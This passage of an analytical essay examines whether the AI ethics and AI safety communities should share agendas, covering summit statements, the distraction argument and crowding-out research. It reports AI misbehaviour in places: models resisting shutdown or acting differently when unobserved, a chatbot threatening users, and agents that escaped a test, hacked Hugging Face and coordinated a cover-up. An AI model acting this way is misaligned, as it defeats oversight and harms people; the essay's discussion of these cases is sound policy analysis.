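One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. Another objection is that the model is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and calls for computer simulations and better monitoring, but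 does not say where the critical thresholds lie. The 2040 story shows that the accumulative route is conceivable but does not show that it is likely.

Even if the theory is right, it gives the ethics community only part of what it wants. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Misinformation and declining trust in government plausibly affect a civilisation's survival, but a lender wrongly refusing a few thousand people probably does not. The theory would give the safety community reason to care about those refusals only if they contributed to a larger breakdown, whereas ethics researchers think they are wrong in themselves.

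The two routes also call for different remedies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developing advanced systems. Accumulative risks need many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh would combine the two in layers. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each layer.

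### Power as the common cause

Another argument is that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected by who makes the decisions. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased algorithms, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in inequality far more extreme than today's.

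Some campaigners go further and treat concentrated power as the root of both kinds of harm. A handful of companies decide what to build, how fast to build it and where to deploy it, with little outside oversight. If their systems are crude, they impose bad decisions on people who never agreed to them, and if the systems become superhuman, the companies impose a risk of extinction on everyone. The campaigners argue that a coalition doesn't have to agree on which of these is coming, because it would do much the same in either case: slow the companies down, challenge the hype and demand public control.

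This is probably the best basis for a political alliance, since it gives both groups the same opponent. But it doesn't remove the disagreement about how capable AI will become. People who expect only crude systems have good reason to regulate how companies use them, but less reason to stop the research, because benefits can more easily outweigh a smaller harm. The disagreement therefore returns when the coalition discusses the training pause.

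Some dangers do not depend on who holds power. A publicly owned laboratory with good intentions could still build a misaligned system and lose control of it. The central control that Kasirzadeh recommends to guard against decisive risks would also give considerable power to whoever ran it, so a campaigner who mainly fears concentrated power might well oppose it.

### When somebody has to divide the money

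Sunstein designed his theory mainly for judges, who have to decide the case in front of them and can often agree on who wins without a theory. Regulators and funders need reasons because they have to decide how much of something to provide.

Suppose the audits in the example become law, and the new regulator has 20 inspectors. Checking a hiring tool takes one inspector a year, and checking a frontier model takes five inspectors a year. The ethics group wants to inspect 20 hiring tools because people are applying for jobs now, while the safety group wants to inspect four frontier models. An even split would cover ten tools and two models. Neither group's reasoning supports that split, although both asked for "independent audits". People are then likely to revive the distraction argument, along with the doubts that Roytburg and Miller report about whether the ethics community's recommendations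 are workable.

The other shared measures involve similar choices. Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident, which might include a wrongly refused benefit, a model that resists shutdown in a laboratory test, or both. Liability can compensate an individual victim, but it offers little after a disaster so large that the company cannot pay or no victims survive to sue.

Some costs, however, don't need to be divided between present harms and catastrophic risk. A legal right to inspect a company's systems costs about the same whichever harm the inspectors are looking for, and so do a reporting office and a staff that understands the technology. Baum similarly argued in 2018 that making near-term policy would build skills and institutions that governments could later use for advanced AI. The case for a shared agenda is therefore most convincing when the institution doesn't yet exist,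 and weaker when both causes must compete for an institution's fixed budget.

Agreements of this kind can also break when circumstances change. Someone who wants to protect a rare plant only for its possible medical value may lose interest when chemists find none, while an ally who feels a duty to nature will still want to protect it. Similarly, several alarming laboratory results could persuade the safety group that audits are too slow and that only a pause would be enough. The ethics group, which supported audits for different reasons, would have no reason to change its position.

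Stix and Maas concede much of this, acknowledging that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle and presenting it as a "stopgap" rather than a permanent settlement. They also warn that agreements that stop at vague principles could give both communities the worst of both worlds. By that standard, a joint text is worth attempting if it commits its signatories to a reporting office, but hardly worth the effort if it commits them only to "trustworthy AI."

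Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a stopgap they call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each community states its priorities and leaves the other's alone. They think it can hold a broad coalition together and present a united front to regulators. But it can last longer than intended, and it lets people mention the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. They also found that 95.4% of the papers they examined did not engage substantially with the divide between the communities.

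Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice, though written about research, not petitions, offers a partial remedy. Signatories could agree on the measures and publish their reasons separately. Officials would then know, before dividing the inspectors, which signatories would want more spent on hiring tools and which on frontier models.

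## The case that a shared agenda weakens attention to catastrophic risk

In 2019 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper that called the disconnect between near-term and long-term concerns "a mistake". In 2025 he told governments that it would also be a mistake to put extreme risks, AI acceleration, diversity and societal harms on one summit agenda. Writing in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he thought this would probably worsen tensions between the communities and "at best result in watered down outputs". The two positions are compatible, because researchers can easily read each other's papers, while diplomats at a summit have two days to agree on one text.

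People on the safety side rarely object to work on present harms as such. Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, expected to find each camp telling the other to step back. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, he reports that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". The safety side's narrower argument against shared agendas is that catastrophic risk gets less attention when it has to share a meeting, a text, a set of remedies or a name with other problems.

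### Two days of ministers' time

Time at a summit is limited, and ministers are likely to spend it on the subjects they know. A labour minister already has a department, a budget and a policy on automation, but hardly any minister has a position on AI models that resist being shut down, so a discussion that starts with such models will tend to drift back to jobs.

Safety researchers add, as the British government did in 2023, that present harms can be addressed in other forums. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the United Nations, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI among them. Frontier AI had no equivalent forum, according to the *Spring Newsletter* of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). On this argument, summit time spent on bias repeats work done elsewhere, and no other forum makes up for the time taken from loss of control. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* similarly argues that the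 series needs a niche to survive among competing forums, and that this niche became less clear as the scope of the first three summits grew.

Organisers can answer this concern by reserving time for catastrophic risk. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), an Oxford report with 30 authors including Yoshua Bengio, came out a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. Its central proposal was to keep the summits focused on advanced AI and split them into two tracks, one for high-stakes safety.

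A wider agenda might also attract more attention in total. Häggström argues that interest in one research field can also benefit a neighbouring one if it makes people care about AI's consequences in general. But a two-day programme is much closer to zero-sum, and a larger audience does little for a subject kept out of the main hall. Paris attracted more than 1,000 participants, including several dozen heads of state, but the organisers gave the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment set in motion at Bletchley, a back room.

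### What every government can sign

Drafters who need every signature tend to cut whatever one party rejects. Almost any government will agree that AI should treat people fairly, but many doubt that a system could ever act against human control, so drafters are most likely to cut warnings about loss of control. At Bletchley, the October draft warned about AI systems that seek influence, but the final text did not include that warning in plain words. Safety researchers worry that readers will conclude that governments considered the risk and judged it minor.

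Diplomats do seek wording that many countries can accept, but this can weaken commitments on present harms as well as on catastrophic risk. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, told Davies in the Euronews article *'Devoid of any meaning'* that a search for "the smallest common denominator" among many countries often ends in platitudes. Her complaint was about a present harm. She said that on fundamental rights, the Paris signatories had "just committed to talking more".

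Familiar subjects can also be controversial. The United States reportedly disliked the references to diversity and inclusivity in the Paris text, and Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that it had also ruled out any mention of existential risk. One government objected to something each community cares about. Which claims survive depends on who is negotiating, and a change of president can alter that in a few weeks.

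### Why the 2023 statement is one sentence long

The Center for AI Safety avoided the problem by publishing little except the contested claim. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the choice to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about which dangers were most likely and what to do about them, so they kept the statement to 22 words. Hendrycks said they did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message".

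Hendrycks also wanted to correct the impression that only a "handful of doomers" were worried. Many people in the field had voiced their concerns only in private, and the letter was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center for AI Safety describes the aim as creating "common knowledge", meaning that experts who take the risk seriously know that their colleagues do too.

The Statement on AI Risk makes only one claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a signature clearly endorses that claim. If the statement had also covered bias and lost jobs, readers could not have told which of the three concerns persuaded Geoffrey Hinton to sign. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" had this weakness, since Moshe Vardi signed it while disagreeing with almost every line.

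In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the letter weakened the later and better sentence. For years, opponents used the letter to suggest that anyone who feared extinction must have wanted an immediate pause, which was usually untrue.

One reply is that narrow statements, including the extinction statement, are also vague. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The policy writer Dean Ball still objected that its signatories had avoided the hard part, because any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark answered that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour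 was far easier to regulate than superintelligence.

Ball's objection has force, and it shows that wanting many signatures can lead drafters to write an imprecise text even when they have only one agenda. Still, readers can tell from the 2023 sentence what the signatories fear, though not what they would do about it, whereas Bletchley's phrase "unintended issues of control" leaves even the fear unclear.

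### A bias audit and a system that hides

To test whether a hiring program discriminates, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This method assumes that the program scores the auditor's applications the same way it scores everyone else's, which is a safe assumption for a simple scoring tool.

The assumption fails for the systems that safety researchers fear most. A model that has learned to avoid correction might behave well whenever it detects a test, so an evaluator has to give it chances to disable its monitoring or hide what it is doing, and check whether its behavior changes when it seems to be unobserved. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In a statement issued after the Paris summit, Anthropic said its research showed that models not trained very carefully can deceive users and pursue unintended goals,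 even when the training looks innocuous. Passing a bias audit is no evidence that a model is free of these problems. A government that required only bias audits could believe it had dealt with "AI risk" when nobody had tested for the danger that could be irreversible.

Rules for frontier models bind a few companies and need close work with security experts, while rules on bias affect employers, banks and public offices across society. For this reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the Trump administration to accept frontier model rules more easily, and thought that tying them to rules on bias would make acceptance less likely.

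Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the 2023 sentence and collect signatures, replied to the distraction argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME. They called this argument the most common concern they had heard about the statement. They reject the choice between present and future dangers because they think both have the same causes.

One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of a program meant to allocate health care by need. It estimated need from past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The racing program that circles for coins went wrong in the same way, because its designers also rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted. The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which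 threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

They propose four measures: democratic oversight of the computing power and data behind AI; independent audits; human oversight of critical decisions, with a ban on very risky uses such as autonomous weapons; and more public money for research on safety and social impact. They point out that audits have already found bias in facial recognition and could find systems "subverting human control". In the press release, Hendrycks similarly described the extinction risk as something to confront while "we grapple with immediate AI risks". The organisers therefore supported a broader policy agenda than their narrow one-sentence statement suggests.

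Their reply supports a shared right of inspection better than it supports shared inspections, because inspectors need different skills for each kind of harm. The two kinds of harm also have only partly the same cause. The designers of the health program could replace spending with a better measure of illness once somebody noticed the error. If a system concealed its aims, its designers would have no visible error to correct. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two kinds of harm "sometimes differs".

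### The word "safety"

For most of the 2010s, a small group used the term "AI safety" for a largely theoretical danger. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported for Semafor that by March 2024 people were applying the term to everything from extinction to the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated pictures. The new American AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

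Eliezer Yudkowsky considers it a practical error to use one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. "You want different names", he told Albergotti, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". If one phrase covers both, a company can announce that it has doubled its safety staff, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone is working on the first problem.

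Yudkowsky's substitute was "AI notkilleveryoneism". The word is deliberately ugly and hard to apply to other issues, since nobody could present a fairer mortgage program as an achievement in notkilleveryoneism. It never spread far beyond people who already agreed with him. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023), which he co-founded, put "alignment" in brackets after it in a post on its website. A name that needs explaining keeps its meaning but loses most of its audience. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had simpler advice, telling Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

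One version of the argument is political. Someone who had attended a meeting of the committee that advised the White House on AI told Albergotti they feared "safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". A later blog post, *Alignment and Safety Part One*, contends that this happened, and that the Trump administration and technology interests used the confusion to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, though it judges the damage to be modest.

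Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes the history. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that Britain tried to narrow it in 2023. Yudkowsky guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the word "to kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson's account would explain the dispute without any such motive, because two groups were already using the word differently when they came into contact in 2023.

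A stricter definition might not have helped much with politicians either. US Vice-President JD Vance opened his speech in Paris by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He meant the Bletchley summit, whose British hosts had defined its scope about as narrowly as safety researchers could have hoped.

### The critics of the Paris summit

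The safety community's main example is the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in its series, which France renamed the AI Action Summit. A few days earlier, Transformer's *Leaked* had printed a draft of the closing statement, which 61 countries and regional blocs later signed without the United States or Britain. At Seoul in 2024, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which frontier models would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The draft contained no thresholds and no plan for setting any. Its drafters promised to keep addressing only one danger, AI's risk to "information integrity", which is a present harm.

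Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft offered "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, found it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

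CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris summit's statement. The institute considered the text extremely vague and lacking in ambition. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* quotes the institute's president, Tegmark, complaining that the drafters had ignored the consensus on smarter-than-human AI "agreed at the Bletchley Park Summit". Tegmark overstated what was agreed there, since the Bletchley signatories never mentioned smarter-than-human systems. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

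### Growth took the time

The critics are right that catastrophic risk nearly vanished from the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Researchers and companies presented on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city. But it is much less clear that present harms took the place of catastrophic risk. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and by Transformer's account the delegates sat through endless promotion of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former minister.

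People who work on present harms felt just as neglected. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement failed to address "real-world risks and harms". *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* warned that the idea of a global AI race was putting "narrow industry interests" ahead of the public and drawing attention away from surveillance and job replacement. Jobs and energy were on the official agenda, but governments mostly promised observatories to study them. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the safety side, found discussion of current harms "notably muted".

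The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI fits the same pattern. Lawfare noted that the leaders left out both deepfake fraud, a present harm, and AI-assisted biological threats, a catastrophic risk, while they planned for faster adoption and more energy. If attention to present harms had been crowding out catastrophic risks, the statement should still have covered deepfake fraud.

American pressure explains less of the decision to leave out existential risk than it seems to. The Times reported that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. Yet the leaked draft refers to General Assembly resolutions and discusses AI and the environment, and Transformer found the final text identical. If Washington did make those demands, it failed to get two of the three, and the French organisers had their own reasons for leaving out existential risk.

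A defender of the dilution argument can still say that once a series of summits is no longer specifically about frontier AI, the next host can use it for other purposes, including promoting its own start-ups. That is plausible, but the Paris summit cannot settle the question, because the number of guests, the range of topics, the host's aims and the government in Washington had all changed since Bletchley.

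### Too broad or too weak

A thought experiment helps to separate two different objections that the Paris critics were making. If the French had kept every line on jobs, energy and inclusion and added the promised thresholds for severe risk, with a date, Bradley would have had something concrete, Miotti some action to address risk, and the Future of Life Institute much of what it had asked for. Before the summit, the institute's Bello (2024) had recommended clear "red lines" for AI development and the inclusion of the Seoul commitments in European rules. Governments could do all of this and still discuss jobs.

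Amodei's statement asked for three subjects to be at the top of the next summit's programme: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the disruption of the labour market. His call for "greater focus" evidently covered more than catastrophic risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh would have objected even to the improved text, because he thinks the subjects need separate processes. The commentator Daniel Eth probably would have too. Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* quotes him accusing the drafters of sidestepping loss of control "to instead focus on DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Both would have thought that a narrow statement with no commitments at least kept the severe risk in view, while the Future of Life Institute would have considered it another vague text.

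Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons, and refusing was a poor way to express either one. Britain cited a lack of clarity on global governance and too little on national security, while the United States reportedly disliked the multilateralism and the language of diversity. Most headlines grouped the two refusals together. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, counted them as another missed chance for cooperation, although the institute had itself urged countries not to sign.

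## The case that joint statements serve present harms badly

The pause letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which compares language models to parrots because the models string together likely words without understanding what the words mean. Within days, the paper's listed authors rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March 2023 by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). Critics of joint statements still rely on much of the reply's reasoning.

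### Two replies in 2023

The four authors agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media, which they had recommended in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also accused the drafters of addressing none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media that endangers public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

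This criticism was partly unfair. The drafters' first question was about propaganda, and they wrote that decisions about AI must not go to "unelected tech leaders". Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces that line, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed it. But the drafters left out the workers and the stolen data.

Gebru and colleagues' deeper objection was about responsibility. They argued that warning of "powerful digital minds" implies that the machine acts, when companies choose what to build and where to use it. Readers may then trust a chatbot too much and blame it instead of its maker when it fails. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance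 and workers traumatised by filtering models' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The executive committee of FAccT, the ethics community's main conference, replied more gently that June, a few weeks after the extinction statement. The committee and its co-signatories did not mention extinction or criticise anyone. They welcomed calls to protect the public, pointed to biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and said researchers had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". They asked policymakers to use the tools that already exist to design, audit or resist AI systems.

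More than 150 people had signed the text when VentureBeat reported on it, and the list later passed 250. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini signed, as did several people from the safety side, including David Krueger, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Alan Chan. They could sign because the text called for using known remedies and did not address the dispute about superintelligence.

### The distraction argument, step by step

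Critics rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators, journalists and donors have limited time and money.
2. AI already harms people, often those with little power, whereas an AI catastrophe is a guess about the future.
3. Extinction would be so bad that anyone who accepts even a small chance of it will see present harms as minor.
4. Attention and money therefore move from known victims to hypothetical ones.
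5. AI companies gain from this, because warnings about future systems cost them little and make their products sound powerful.

Whether attention really moves is a question for surveys and experiments. The other steps rest on claims about ethics, probability and motive.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that longtermists rank extinction above every other harm because they use expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. If the future could contain 100 trillion people, a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives on average. By this measure, no campaign for 50,000 families wrongly refused a benefit could compete. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities come from expert opinion, unlike the odds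 of a coin toss, and that no number of future people can outweigh a violated right. They write that the two perspectives will stay at odds until longtermists give up this method, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to concern about extinction. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 800 million lives, without counting anybody unborn. Anyone who rejects Hubinger's conclusion has to dispute the 10%. Many critics do, and the dispute is then about what AI will be able to do, which Bristow and colleagues had already identified as the deepest disagreement between the sides.

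Critics have two main reasons for calling the danger speculative. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, warned after Geoffrey Hinton's public alarm that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Emily Bender attributed the alarm to an illusion, arguing in testimony to Congress that people use their own understanding to make sense of a program's output, credit the program with that understanding, and can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios". This explanation covers a chatbot that seems to want things, but it applies less well to a program that goes wrong without understanding anything, like the one that drives in circles for points in a racing game.

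As evidence that money has moved, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research. They add that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators chosen to lead the US Senate's AI forums. These facts show influence, but not that ethics research lost anything, because Open Philanthropy might never have paid for it.

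Fidutam, a youth-led group, told those same Senate forums in its *AI Insight Forum Statement* that effective altruists' focus on existential risk "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". But Fidutam's members consult the Future of Life Institute and told Congress to reject the "false choice" between near-term and long-term risks. People can evidently believe the distraction argument and still want a shared agenda.

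On the companies' motives, Loi and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction does not threaten any business model. If AI stays controllable, profits continue, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to earn them. By contrast, a duty to pay artists for training data would cost companies money this year. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody is held responsible.

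In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in September 2026, as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But Lennard also notes that AI stocks had just fallen amid the warnings, whereas a marketing campaign would be expected to raise them. Houser replies that a slowdown could give some companies time to raise revenue before selling shares. If calls to race and calls to slow down both count as marketing, it is hard to see what an executive could do that would be evidence against the marketing theory. Even if the warnings are self-serving, they could still be true.

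### Present harms as cover

One charge against joint statements is that mentioning present harms can make matters worse. This is separate from the distraction argument, which is mainly a complaint about texts that leave those harms out, and which a joint statement should therefore answer. A signatory can name bias without having to act on it. A minister can point to the line about bias when somebody asks about a faulty benefits program, and a company that endorses the text looks responsible without changing a product. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called this "rhetorical cover".

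Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, came close to this charge in February 2026, after eighty-six countries, including the United States, had signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi. Kak called it "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and took the wide support as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Wide support doesn't prove this, since many governments might sign a text because it is good. But the head of the American delegation had said a day earlier, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government still signed the declaration. Stuart Russell thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to turn them into binding law.

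Critics also say that warnings about catastrophic AI risk give executives cover by letting them appear as protectors. Published the day after the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the executives who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that rules against future rogue systems would strengthen them further. It compares them to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a similar point about technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe from it.

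Critics often call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. They use the phrase for two different fears: strict licensing that only the largest companies can afford, and self-regulation that spares those companies from liability. A company could want both, but the two fears call for different wording in a statement. Drafters can address the first by exempting small developers and the second by demanding enforceable duties.

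### Who has moved

In 2023 a critic could fairly say that nobody had seen AI agents escape their developers' control and do damage outside, but that changed in the summer of 2026. By Futrelle's account in The Nation, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned the attack and a cover-up on message boards they built for themselves. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own agents. Futrelle told The Nation's left-wing readers to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

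Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against surveillance and military AI, took a similar position that September. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the public can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer said unregulated AI threatens "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". Greer wanted strict rules that hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest firms. Greer also wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and not to let executives write the policy.

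Other commentators on the left and in the independent press moved the same way. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accepted that the executives might be acting out of self-interest but warned that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) appeared a day later on a progressive site. Houser mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders, whom she calls a "newly-converted doomer", had visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nearly all of these people are campaigners, columnists or politicians, so their views are weak evidence of a change among ethics researchers.

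AlgorithmWatch had moved part of the way before the hacks. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods from other fields. They object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy. Their own programme consists of rights impact assessments, studies of how chatbots handle elections, and investigations into data centres and the workers who train AI. They also suggest that rights violations can erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

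The AI Now Institute has kept its focus on corporate power. In a piece on large-scale models, its researchers called AGI a "fuzzy term" and suspected that the label "foundation model" was meant to make the products look like unquestionable science. Kak likewise complained in New Delhi that the text protected the industry and not the public.

Gebru has not changed her position. In an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), two days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she called the claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She said the executives advertise faulty systems as superintelligent to avoid liability under existing laws. In November, Duran introduced another interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), by asking whether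 the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources.

Houser accepts that the Hugging Face attack showed a dangerous technology at work, but she objects to calling it an escape. In her view, OpenAI built a weapon, left the safety off and then invited everyone to marvel at it.

### The charge of cover at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration named bias but set out a programme of work only for frontier risk. That looks like cover for neglecting present harms, but it would be cover only if it misled someone, and the British government had announced beforehand that it would leave bias and misinformation to other bodies. One of those bodies, the Council of Europe, opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Negotiations had started before the summit, so the Bletchley signatories deserve little credit for the treaty, but it shows that pointing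 to other forums was more than an excuse.

The Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on present harms did not quiet civil society groups, who issued their own demands the same day. But Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, took the declaration to be mainly about rights and fairness. If an expert could get that impression from a list of ten nouns, a busy minister could too. The declaration probably neglected present harms openly, but with some of the effect of hiding that neglect.

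### Duties that protect both groups

The usual reply to both charges is that drafters should list duties instead of harms, because the same duty on developers can protect both people harmed now and people at risk later. The demands Gebru and colleagues made in 2023 are a good example, though they were not made for that purpose. If developers had to disclose their training data, an artist could check whether a company had copied her work, and a safety evaluator could check whether a model had been trained on dangerous virology.

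Liability for a product's output may be even more useful, because it doesn't require agreement on whether an AI system has goals. Under this rule, OpenAI would be liable for the attack on Hugging Face whether its agents "escaped", as safety researchers would put it, or ran as the company had set them up to, as Houser would. It would also be liable if its chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person. The rule also fits Greer's demand to punish past harm and prevent future harm.

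The overlap is limited. Many safety proposals apply duties only to frontier models, which leaves out most of the software that sorts job applications or welfare claims. Duties on developers also do little about a data centre's use of water, or about who sits on the committee that writes the rules. Much of the damage depends on how the buyer uses the software. A county can use an ordinary program to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and ignore the program's known errors, and the developer may have broken no rule. Gebru and colleagues allowed for this by placing the burden of safety on the companies that deploy generative systems as well as those that build them. To cover the county's program, the duty would have to extend to public bodies and older kinds of software.

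## Whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from biased software, while others think talk of biased software weakens warnings about extinction. Both groups believe that attention to one problem reduces attention to another, an effect called crowding out. Psychologists have studied this idea for decades in relation to environmental problems, and political scientists have recently tested part of it for AI.

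### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber argued in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so their concern about the environment falls when something else alarms them. Researchers later applied this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to climate change and found that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about the climate, according to Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*.

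The hypothesis predicts that someone who becomes more afraid of extinction from AI will worry less about biased hiring programs, and that learning about biased hiring programs will reduce worry about extinction. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival idea, affect generalization, in which worry spills over from one threat to others. If that is right, a statement that mentions both dangers could make readers more concerned about each.

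The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, their average rating of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" more than halved, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

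Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The team, which included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

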